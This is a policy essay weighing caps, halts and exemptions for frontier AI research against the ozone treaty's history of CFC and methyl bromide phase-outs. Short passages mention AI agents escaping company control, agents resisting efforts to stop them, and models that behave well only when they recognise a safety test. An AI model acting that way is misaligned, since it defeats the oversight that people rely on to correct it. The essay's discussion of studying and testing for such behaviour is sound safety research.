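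Some harms from AI, such as break-ins like the one at Hugging Face and deliberate misuse by criminals, can add up as more people use capable agents, even if no threshold is crossed. A cap on research does little directly to reduce these harms, because it leaves current models in use and may even give customers more access to them.

### The cost of delayed benefits

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as quickly as possible, object most strongly that limits would deprive people of AI's benefits in the meantime. Alexander takes this seriously even though he supports Plan A. He calls stopping technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets" and says that even small doses of it lead to avoidable poverty and death. If an AI-assisted cure for cancer arrives a year late, people will die that year whom it could have saved. Slower AI could also slow work on materials, energy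 and mathematics, and each late discovery delays the work that builds on it.

A rough calculation shows what a limit has to achieve to be worth this price. Suppose a delay postpones cures for diseases that kill ten million people a year. With about eight billion people alive, a lower risk of human extinction would save as many lives on average if it fell by

- 0.125 percentage points, for a one-year delay
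- 2.5 percentage points, for a 20-year halt

People who take extinction seriously will find the first figure easy to accept. The second is harder to accept, so the argument from lost benefits is much stronger against a long halt than against a short delay. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would favor delay. It also leaves out the possibility that AI would reduce other dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war, which would favor speed. Alexander thinks those other dangers alone would make it unwise to delay AI for centuries.

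The loss would also be smaller than the total value of AI, because hospitals and laboratories could continue to use existing models. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, they would have more compute to run those models but would wait longer for better ones. Scher and colleagues would permit new models for narrow purposes, but they concede that their halt gives up useful capabilities and would be costly for industry and financial markets.

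Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about Plan A, report that the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan. Alexander expects it to bring a cure for cancer by 2035. These hopes come from a scenario that the plan's supporters wrote, and they hold only if AI is as powerful as the group expects. Alexander admits that he is wrong about everything if AI brings only modest inventions in the 2040s.

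### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and benefit at their competitors' expense. In an October 2025 post, Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge after Amodei outlined legislation in November 2026. He wrote that tests and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use (reported in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

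This objection is economically sound. An audit that costs $5 million takes 0.05 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A share cap could be even harder on a newcomer, because a laboratory with no customers yet uses nearly all its compute for research and could not obey a 15 percent cap.

Lawmakers could exempt developers below a certain size, and Amodei's outline already targets frontier models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A high threshold for regulation would therefore answer most of Sacks's complaint but leave some of the danger.

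Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. That may well be true, but a rule can protect large companies whatever its drafters intended. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, more usefully proposes regulating AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Supporters of stronger limits also argue that racing concentrates power more than regulation does. Kokotajlo calls unchecked self-improvement a "power grab", because whoever controlled the resulting AI might be able to dominate everyone else, including governments. Plan A would make new research public partly so that companies in other countries could catch up. This would erode the leading companies' advantage, so they would probably resist it.

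Sacks does not oppose every slowdown. In September 2026 he told the companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He objected to their request for an antitrust exemption, which he described as a way to "form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that a maker pays for harm its product causes. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that European law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9.

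Brakel also insists that new rules must not shield AI companies from liability, so the two men agree on that much. Liability works well for an ordinary hack or a faulty product, but poorly for a catastrophe so large that the company could not pay or no working court remained to sue in.

### Controls that grow and doubts about the danger

Sacks also expects light rules to become heavy ones. In August 2026 he warned that voluntary standards and tests would turn into a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", referring to the body through which American brokers regulate themselves (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)). He has also called a regulator for AI "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answers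 that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The history of the ozone treaty gives him some support. The parties began with eight chemicals and went on to control about a hundred, including HFCs, which do not harm ozone. But growth alone does not show that a rule has gone wrong. The parties added new chemicals in response to problems that scientists had documented, through amendments that each country could refuse to ratify.

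The draft halt agreement is better evidence for his fear. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the number of chips anyone may own without monitoring would have to fall from 16 to one within about two and a half years to keep the same protection. Scher and colleagues see this danger and want the research ban partly to avoid monitoring ordinary people's computers. But a ban on research is itself a broad power. The draft's voting rule would also let either the United States or China block a change to the controls, so loosening them could be harder than keeping them.

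The draft contains one check on growth. The agency's director could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but they consider this less dangerous than letting perhaps one to ten people control superintelligence. Only someone who expects superintelligence soon would find that comparison persuasive.

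Sacks doubts that such a danger exists. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he calls AI "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe with "very little evidence to support it", though he accepts that frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos create serious cybersecurity problems. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but it records opinions and does not measure the risk itself. The break-in at Hugging Face is firmer evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of their agents, but it does not show that people would be unable to regain control.

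### What evidence would change minds

Scher and colleagues have roughly said what evidence would satisfy them, but it is a years-long record of success in alignment, which could not exist until most of the proposed limits had ended. A quicker test would be to predict, for several models in a row, which dangerous abilities each will have and whether existing safety methods will still work on it. If the predictions were right, developers could stay below the threshold without a complete halt. If they kept failing, the case for stopping first would be much stronger.

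Sacks says he is open to evidence of a real problem. He would find it hard to dismiss agents that did serious damage outside a test and kept going despite determined efforts to stop them, or a disaster whose costs exceeded what the responsible company could pay. Supporters of limits should become less worried if AI took over most AI research for several generations of models and outside investigators found no serious loss of control.

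The argument about regulatory capture is easier to settle. A government could introduce audits and check whether small developers lost customers or investment, and whether the rules stayed within their original scope. If the audits drove out small firms while the largest grew, Sacks would be right that the rules favor large companies, even if he were wrong about the danger of AI.

Evidence of the danger itself may come too late, because an accident severe enough to convince every skeptic might be irreversible. Near misses are therefore especially valuable evidence, but companies have good reasons to keep them quiet. Amodei's proposal to require companies to disclose serious incidents would be far less burdensome than a cap or a halt, and it would give both sides better evidence than forecasts.

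## Whether exemptions can stay narrow

Developed countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and methyl bromide by 2005, but exemptions let patients keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers and farmers keep using methyl bromide for years afterward. The inhaler exemption shrank to nothing as drug companies brought out replacements. The American exemption for methyl bromide started out larger than the limit it replaced and took about a decade to become small.

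### Inhalers and methyl bromide

An asthma inhaler uses a pressurized gas to push a measured dose of medicine into the lungs, and until the 1990s that gas was usually a CFC. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first version of albuterol, a common asthma drug, that used an HFC instead. The agency ended the exemption one drug at a time, as CFC-free products became able to serve the patients who needed them. Companies had to stop selling albuterol inhalers with CFCs at the end of 2008, epinephrine inhalers with CFCs at the end of 2011 and the last few types at the end of 2013. Asthma patients needed inhalers as much in 2013 as in 1996, so the exemption could end only because companies had CFC-free products to sell them. Even so, albuterol inhalers with CFCs stayed on the market for 12 years after the first replacement was approved.

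Limiting methyl bromide went less smoothly. The American baseline was 25,528 tonnes, the amount for 1991, according to the Federal Register (2015), the US government's journal of official rules. By 2003 and 2004, the limit had fallen to 30 percent of that, or about 7,660 tonnes (*2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*). For 2005, the first year of the supposed phase-out, the treaty's parties allowed American users 37 percent of the baseline. The table combines the percentages in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* with the baseline.

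| Year | US request, % of baseline | Parties' approval, % of baseline | Approval in tonnes, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 9,450 |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 8,170 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 6,640 |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 5,360 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 4,260 |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 3,240 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 2,070 |
| 2012 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1,020 |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 560 |

Users could take part of these amounts from old stocks, so factories did not necessarily make more methyl bromide in 2005 than in 2004. But the phase-out did not force American farmers as a group to use less in its first year. PANNA, an anti-pesticide group, blames the Bush administration, which began pressing in 2004 for exemptions, mainly for tomato growers in Florida and elsewhere. The United States had already met the 30 percent limit in 2002, a year early, so by PANNA's account the exemptions interrupted a decline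 that was going well.

The list of approved American uses for 2005 had 16 entries. UNEP's *Annex II* gives 2,865 tonnes for tomatoes, 1,834 for strawberries and 207 for turfgrass, while the smallest entry is 0.9 tonnes for smokehouse ham. Other countries asked for much less. For 2006 the parties allowed the United States to produce or import 6,898 tonnes, more than twice the European Community's ceiling of 3,225 tonnes, according to UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2004). By 2016 only strawberry fields and cured pork remained on the American list.

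### What made the exemption shrink

US exemptions shrank mainly because the government requested less, not because outside review cut its requests. From 2005 to 2013, US requests fell from 39 percent of the baseline to 2.5 percent, and the parties approved between 86 and 95 percent of the requested amount every year. The government may have asked for less because it expected hard questions, but it also turned down many of its own farmers before the parties heard from them.

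For the 2016 exemptions, for example, the EPA invited applications in May 2013. Applicants had to submit data on how much they used, whether alternatives were feasible, what research they were doing into new ones, and how they were reducing use and emissions. The EPA checked these claims against academic and government data and consulted the Department of Agriculture. It then refused golf course superintendents and growers of walnuts, figs, grapes, tomatoes and peppers, among others, because it found that they all had feasible alternatives. Rice millers and pet food makers, who had held exemptions for 2014, did not apply.

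The remaining request went to the Ozone Secretariat in January 2014, and the final American rule appeared in October 2015. According to the Federal Register, each permit covered one kilogram for one calendar year, and the holder could not carry it over to the next. A grower who wanted more had to make the case again with new evidence. The burden of applying probably helped keep exemptions narrow, since a farmer with a tolerable substitute had little reason to reapply every year.

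The procedure had weaknesses. The EPA said a full round took up to three years. The agency was still inviting applications in 2016, for exemptions in 2019. It also removed the time limit on using methyl bromide on cured pork so that processors could use up leftover stock after 2016.

Other exempt uses never went through this process. Fumigators who treat goods for quarantine or before shipment must keep records and report their use, and they may not use this methyl bromide in homes or restaurants, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, but the treaty caps neither this use nor feedstock. Reimann and colleagues say feedstock leaks are one reason the ozone layer is recovering more slowly than it could. If factories use 100,000 tonnes of a chemical as feedstock, the 0.5 percent leak that the negotiators assumed is 500 tonnes, and a 3 percent leak is 3,000. The error grows with the exempt amount,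 which nobody has to justify each year.

The inhaler and farming exemptions therefore shrank under rules that the feedstock exclusion lacks. Permits expired, users had to look for alternatives, and someone other than the user decided whether an alternative was good enough. An AI agreement could copy all of these rules. Most plans for compute caps published so far don't, since nobody has to apply for the uses they exclude.

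### Four candidates for an AI exemption

The ozone treaty's essential-use test covers need, alternatives, efforts to use less, and existing stocks. In AI, the existing stock is the models that companies have already trained. It is a better stock than one of CFCs because running a model does not use it up. Anyone who wants an exemption to build a stronger model should first have to show why existing models are not enough.

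Safety research easily passes the first part of the test, since the limits exist to give it time. Whether it has an alternative depends on the project. A team that wants to read a model's internal workings or test a monitor can usually use an existing model, so it needs compute but not a new frontier model. A project needs a stronger model only if the danger it studies doesn't appear in existing ones.

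Medicine is the most sympathetic case, but it needs an exemption less often than one might expect. A hospital that runs an existing model is a customer, and the proposed caps do not limit service to customers. A research group that trains a specialized model, say to predict how proteins fold, does little to speed up AI research, and even the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would allow such models. The remaining case is a company that wants to train a more capable general model because it might cure diseases. The company could well be right about the cures, but its claim of need rests on hopes for a model that does not exist yet. It can nearly always adapt an existing model instead, and it should have to try that first. Under the looser test for methyl bromide, by contrast, almost any AI company could claim market disruption.

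Cyber defense has a stronger claim to urgency, because attackers could use a model like the one Anthropic held back to find flaws in common software. Defenders can do much of their work with existing models, again as ordinary customers, but last year's model may not be an adequate alternative if criminals or a hostile state get a stronger one. However, a model trained to find flaws so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws to exploit, so an exemption would produce the danger it was meant to reduce.

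A small emergency allowance would fit this case better than a standing exemption. The ozone treaty's 20-tonne emergency allowance for methyl bromide is 0.08 percent of the American baseline. The same fraction of a company's yearly research compute is about seven hours' worth. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a new attack but far too little to train a new one from scratch.

The conditional pacing that IFP favors would avoid part of the problem. The government would list the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, rather than the uses that are exempt, so hospitals and software engineers would not have to apply for exemptions. But companies could do any research the government had not thought to list, and automated research is likely to produce new kinds quickly.

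National security uses are the most likely to win an exemption, but the test suits them least. A government can always say that it needs a military model, and if the model's purpose and abilities are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the government has an alternative or has kept the use to a minimum. Each government would therefore judge every part of the test for itself. The methyl bromide test already let each government judge one part, whether losing the chemical would disrupt a market, and the United States used that test to obtain exemptions larger than its previous limit.

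### The line between safety and capabilities

Safety research also makes models more capable, which complicates what would otherwise be the easiest exemption to grant. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and that method also made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people. Similarly, Anthropic gave its agents the problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A good solution would make strong models safer and also let a company get more useful work out of them. In both cases the safety benefit and the commercial benefit come from the same experiment, so they can't be separated even if researchers are honest about their motives.

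Lifland and colleagues expect regulators to find the distinction very difficult, partly because companies know far more than regulators about what an experiment is for, and partly because most research will be a mixture of both. The AI Futures Project, where they work, has proposed two main ways around this problem.

One way to keep exemptions narrow is to classify research by its effect instead of its purpose. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities research if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. AI classifiers and people would sort the logged jobs. Each public report would then describe a random sample of, say, 30 exempt projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, so that outsiders could see what a company was treating as exempt. Taken literally, the definition leaves almost nothing exempt, because even a better monitor makes a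 model easier to sell. Larsen and Dean accept that many edge cases exist and say the exact wording matters little as long as exempt work can't bring large gains in capability.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a fuller definition along the same lines. Limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress, and the definition should hold up when companies relabel their projects and be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions, but they exempt "narrow safety activities" so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also ignore projects that use very little compute,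 so many small safety teams would not have to argue that their work is exempt. If the safety exemption proves too hard to judge, they would consider dropping it.

The other way is to require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the results. Lifland and colleagues would start at only 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies used all of it for capabilities. They would adjust the rules until the research produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and only then raise the share to about 25 percent. Researchers could ask auditors to let them keep particular details secret, but not advances in capability.

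Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that companies would be reluctant to use their best models and code in experiments they had to publish, so readers might learn little from the published work about the systems that matter most. If that happened, auditors could instead estimate how much a company would gain by putting the results of its safety work into its products, and the government could adjust the required share accordingly.

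The tolerable amount of leakage depends on how large the exempt share becomes. In one projection, Lifland and colleagues assume that spending 25 percent of compute on safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capabilities directly, so one-fifth of the safety share leaks. Since their rules leave only 5 percent for ordinary capabilities research, this leakage doubles the effective amount. The effect is even larger if the cap falls while total compute grows. The table assumes the same leakage rate for the imaginary firm discussed earlier, which triples its compute every year under a stepped cap. The firm's exempt research share is 11 percent, as in Larsen and Dean's example company after the shift.

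| Year | Capabilities research under the cap | Exempt research | Leakage | Cap plus leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 11 | 2 | 66 |
| 1 | 48 | 33 | 7 | 55 |
| 2 | 32 | 99 | 20 | 52 |
| 3 | 16 | 297 | 59 | 75 |

By the third year the firm gets more than three times as much capabilities work from its exempt research as from the research the cap allows, and more in total than it did at the start. Larsen and Dean's strict definition should leak less than a fifth. But even a leak of one-twentieth would come to 15 units in the third year, nearly as much as the cap. A regulator who expects leakage could count a fraction of exempt compute against the cap, or put a separate ceiling on it in chip-hours.

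In Gan's model, too, a regulator needs to learn how large such leakage is before deciding which shares are acceptable. This favors Lifland's small start over an immediate promise of 25 percent.

Someone will have to keep answering questions about any line a regulator draws. The draft treaty to halt AI development gives this job to a permanent office. Under Article VIII, researchers, organizations and governments could ask the office whether a project is restricted, or ask it to move the line. Feedstock might have been easier to control if the ozone treaty had given an office the same power over its definitions.

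### A stronger model built for study

Suppose the imaginary firm wants to find out whether more capable models hide their intentions during safety tests. It proposes to train a model much more capable than its best current one, study it for three months and never sell it. The training would take 10 units of compute, and the firm asks for that compute not to count toward its cap of 48.

The need is real, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would make most other safety evidence unreliable. Existing models offer a partial alternative, since researchers can deliberately train a weaker model to behave deceptively and check whether their tests catch it. The firm could reply with Amodei's old argument against a pause, that experiments on weak models reveal little about the dangers of strong ones. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the firm needs an exemption. If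 the firm expects to train a model this strong within the cap next year, it can study that model before putting it to work.

To keep the use small, the firm could stop training at the lowest level at which the behavior appears, keep a single copy on isolated machines, and bar the model from helping with any other research. It could also let other companies' safety teams study the model so they don't have to build their own, and delete it after three months.

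The firm could not delete what its engineers had learned from training the model. They would know which data and methods worked, so the next such model would be cheaper and quicker to build. Publishing everything, as the transparency rule requires, would also give all the firm's competitors a recipe for a stronger model. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, training a more capable model is always capabilities research, whatever the reason for it, so this project would count.

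That seems the right answer. The firm may still train the model, but it has to take the 10 units from its own 48 and give up other research. A company that badly wants to know whether its models deceive people will make that trade. If several companies need the answer and none can spare enough units alone, a regulator could approve one shared run with an end date and slightly reduce each participant's cap to compensate.

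### Whether exemptions are worth the risk

Exemptions are partly a way to win consent, and the history of the American methyl bromide rules suggests that this can work. In 1993 the EPA set a complete phase-out for 2001, years earlier than the treaty would require. In 1998 Congress forbade the agency to end production before 2005, told it to follow the treaty's schedule, and authorized exemptions, according to the Federal Register. Congress was evidently willing to overrule a deadline it thought too strict. Under the later deadline and the exemptions, use fell to a small fraction of its earlier level by 2013. Environmentalists could fairly answer that the extra years of emissions did serious harm and that many growers who received exemptions in 2005 could have managed without them.

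The opposite worry is that companies will shift their growth into exempt work. The ozone treaty exempted feedstock on the assumption that little of it would escape, and the problem grew under that exemption. AI companies would be more tempted to exploit an exemption, because renaming a project is much easier than disguising a tonne of CFC-12, and the same chips and researchers can do both limited and exempt work.

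On balance, the exemptions worth granting are those that specify a quantity and an end date. Safety research is harder to fit into this scheme, because the point of slowing down is to do more of it, and a safety exemption that shrank like the one for strawberries would defeat that purpose. The total amount of exempt safety research could grow while each project's permission still expired and renewal depended on what the project had produced since the last one. Lifland and colleagues would drop the carve-outs for testing, monitoring and safety if these made their age limit on research models too complicated or too easy to game.

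### A military exemption

A company that abused a medical exemption would weaken a treaty, but governments could punish the company and keep the treaty in force. A general military exemption would change the treaty itself, because the United States and China would each have agreed to slow their companies while keeping the right to race in secret. Each would have to assume that the other was using that right. Companies could then continue their research as military contractors.

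If each country could set aside 15 percent of its chips for military research, it would legally have about ten times as much as the AI Futures Project thinks a cheater could hide from inspectors under Plan A.

The ozone treaty gave armed forces no general exemption. They kept halon fire extinguishers in aircraft and armored vehicles, largely by drawing on recycled halon, which does not count as production. An AI treaty could similarly let armed forces run any existing model but count their training and research against the national limit. They would keep every ability they have today. However, their governments would have to let somebody count the chips at military sites. A government that refused should at least accept a fixed, published ceiling on its military research, because the other side would otherwise plan for the worst.

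## Whether AI research has substitutes, as ozone-depleting chemicals did

Most of the ozone treaty's phase-out depended on substitutes, as did the end of the inhaler exemption. Refrigerator makers, foam producers and electronics factories gave up CFCs once they had alternatives that worked. It is much less clear what an AI company would use in place of automated research.

### How DuPont came to support limits

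Chemists at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and refrigerator makers adopted them because earlier coolants were toxic or flammable. The American company DuPont became the largest producer. By the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers worldwide.

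In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy ozone. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also lobbied for delay. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Meanwhile, consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and had too many factories, so CFC prices stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade.

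By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 brought regulation back into view, and DuPont changed its position over the next three years:

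- In June 1986 two of its scientists began a review, which concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss.
- In September 1986 the company publicly supported an international limit on production.
- In 1987 it accepted the treaty's 50 percent cut, although its officials would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the ten-year phase-out that EPA wanted.
- On March 4, 1988, Heckert was still telling senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the critical Greenpeace report *Du Pont*.
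- Later that month, after a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

### Why a ban could pay

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, but the coolant makes up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $5 worth of CFCs. A substitute at five times the price adds $20, and one at ten times the price adds $45, or 9 percent. Most buyers would pay that, and once a ban took effect, no competitor could offer them the cheaper gas.

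The new chemicals also required difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, so few companies could make them. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that regulation could turn a mature, barely profitable business into a lucrative one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* reports that DuPont's executives also saw that limits on supply would raise the price of CFCs in the meantime. A DuPont manager explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

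DuPont's plan did not work out perfectly. The company hoped to sell electronics factories a replacement for the CFC-113 they used to clean circuit boards, but the factories switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress also taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and put limits on HCFCs, which DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs.

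The American government also expected to gain. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reproduces the EPA's estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | All parties follow the treaty | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |

The benefits come from preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer, along with many other cancers and cataracts, by 2165. Their estimated value depends heavily on how one values deaths that far in the future. But even if EPA overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of 50, they would still have exceeded the costs. Sunstein's figures for the whole world show a smaller ratio of benefits to costs, with benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion up to 2060. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* disputes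 the common claim that the treaty achieved its goals at minimal cost.

### Whether the substitutes or the controls came first

Historians disagree about why the industry changed sides. Sunstein, citing Edward Parson's history of the negotiations, writes that American companies began to shift in 1986, apparently because they had made progress on substitutes. European officials suspected at the time that American producers had developed substitutes in secret. If so, the treaty mainly confirmed a change that technology had already made possible.

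Other accounts say that regulation came first. According to the Stimson Center, companies began looking seriously for alternatives once they saw that controls were inevitable. The environmental group NRDC had sued EPA and won a settlement that required a decision on American CFC production by 1986. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, without a treaty, American companies might have been the only ones barred from using CFCs. Scott Barrett, another of Sunstein's sources, quotes DuPont's warning that unless an agreement was broad, production would move to countries outside it.

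Some of the disagreement is about governments rather than companies. Richard Benedick, who took part in the American deliberations, credits a White House cost-benefit study with breaking the deadlock in Washington. Parson gives more credit for the 50 percent cut to American officials who held an extreme negotiating position for months.

Maxwell and Briscoe's account fits the evidence best. DuPont had candidate substitutes in the laboratory years before the treaty, but dropped them when it expected no regulation and returned to them when regulation seemed likely. By the time of the negotiations, the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. The controls therefore created a market for chemicals that were already under development. Sunstein is less certain, and thinks concern for public relations probably mattered too, since CFCs were not very profitable. On either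 view, the treaty is good evidence that limits can bring a half-developed substitute to market, but it is weak evidence about whether they can produce one that nobody has started on.

The substitutes also solved only the problem that the rules measured, ozone depletion. Carmakers chose HFC-134a for air conditioning. Some car executives were already worried about its effect on the climate in 1997, nearly two decades before the parties agreed on the Kigali schedule for HFCs. A company that profits from one substitute may resist the next. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a newer family of coolants and sought the EPA's help to hold off more environmentally friendly ones.

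### Other ways to get the benefits of AI research

For AI research, "substitute" can mean two things. A company might find another way to get the benefits, as refrigerator makers did, or another way to reach the capability that the limit is supposed to delay. A regulator would welcome the first kind of substitute and try to prevent the second.

The most direct replacement for automated research is research led by people, with AI writing code on request but not running projects. If METR is right that Anthropic made two years' progress in one and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, the company would have made about 1.2 years' progress without AI, or 60 percent of what it actually made. If AI's share was below half, as Tadepalli's recheck suggests, the figure would be more than 75 percent. So society could still get most of the progress, and people would understand more of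 how it happened. But no company would choose this alone while its competitors kept their agents.

Specialized models can replace general ones for some purposes, such as predicting how proteins fold. They don't meet the needs of a customer who wants one system to read contracts, write software and answer questions. They can also be tools for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent.

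Wider use of existing models is a more promising substitute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Some of those firms may need better models, but many have probably not yet made much use of the ones they can already buy.

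Existing AI abilities are also getting cheaper quickly. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, summarized in its *Economic impact of AI*. The study used five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. The rate varies a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about threefold a year on one set of mathematics problems and more than 24-fold on another.

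A cap on research would slow this decline but probably not end it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the computing power needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test by a factor of about 3.2 a year. This is well below the factor of 13, though the two estimates cover different models. Much of the remaining decline presumably comes from cheaper chips and price competition, which the cap would not restrict.

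### What a company loses by falling behind

Serving customers could replace some of the income that a company expects from its next model, and Larsen and Dean's cap would free a lot of computing power for this. But falling prices, which help customers, make it hard to keep earning money from an old model. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year, a company has to sell 13 times as much to earn the same revenue. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best free models that run on a home computer are at most about a year behind the frontier, and infers that companies can't easily keep an advantage at a fixed level of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, so the company could not afford to fall behind for long.

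Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas was inside, because either kept the food cold, but customers with a hard problem care whether they have the best AI model or last year's. Being ahead also helps a company attract researchers and investors, build its next model sooner and influence the rules for everyone else. None of the four replacements provides these advantages, which depend on how a company's model compares with its rivals'.

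For the same reason, a limit that applies to everyone hurts each company much less than one it adopts alone. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both slow to half speed, the rival needs 12 months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader keeps its lead for longer. DuPont wanted similar protection and supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would not gain a competitive advantage.

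A fixed ceiling on capability is worse for the leader than a slower pace, because followers can catch up with less compute while the leader waits. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the leader's path with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half. Leading companies would therefore have more reason to accept a cap on research than a limit like Pachocki's, unless the ceiling kept rising.

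### Other routes to the restricted capability

The easiest way around a limit on compute is to need less of it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Cunningham and colleagues collect several other estimates. The table shows how long the required compute would take to fall to a tenth at each rate.

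| What the estimate covers | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| Pretraining at the frontier | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Capability overall, Epoch AI | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| All stages of development, highest estimate | 10-fold | 1 year |

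A regulator who expects a limit on training runs to hold for five years could therefore be right, or could find that it lasts one. The low figure for small models is important because it suggests that many improvements work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the compute used for training. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 4 to 10 increases capability from 40 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. If AI works even roughly like this, a cap would be much harder to evade than the table suggests.

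But companies may have found large-scale improvements mainly because they had a lot of compute and looked for ways to use it. DuPont neglected its substitutes while customers could buy cheap CFCs. A cap could similarly push AI researchers toward methods that work with little compute, which they have had less reason to look for. The CFC limits were meant to prompt a search for substitutes, but the same response in AI would undermine the cap.

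Developers can also shift work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which was Kaplan's main objection to a limit based on perplexity. A cap on all research compute would cover both. Outsiders can't yet say how much reinforcement learning replaces a given amount of pretraining, because companies have published little about how reinforcement learning improves with scale.

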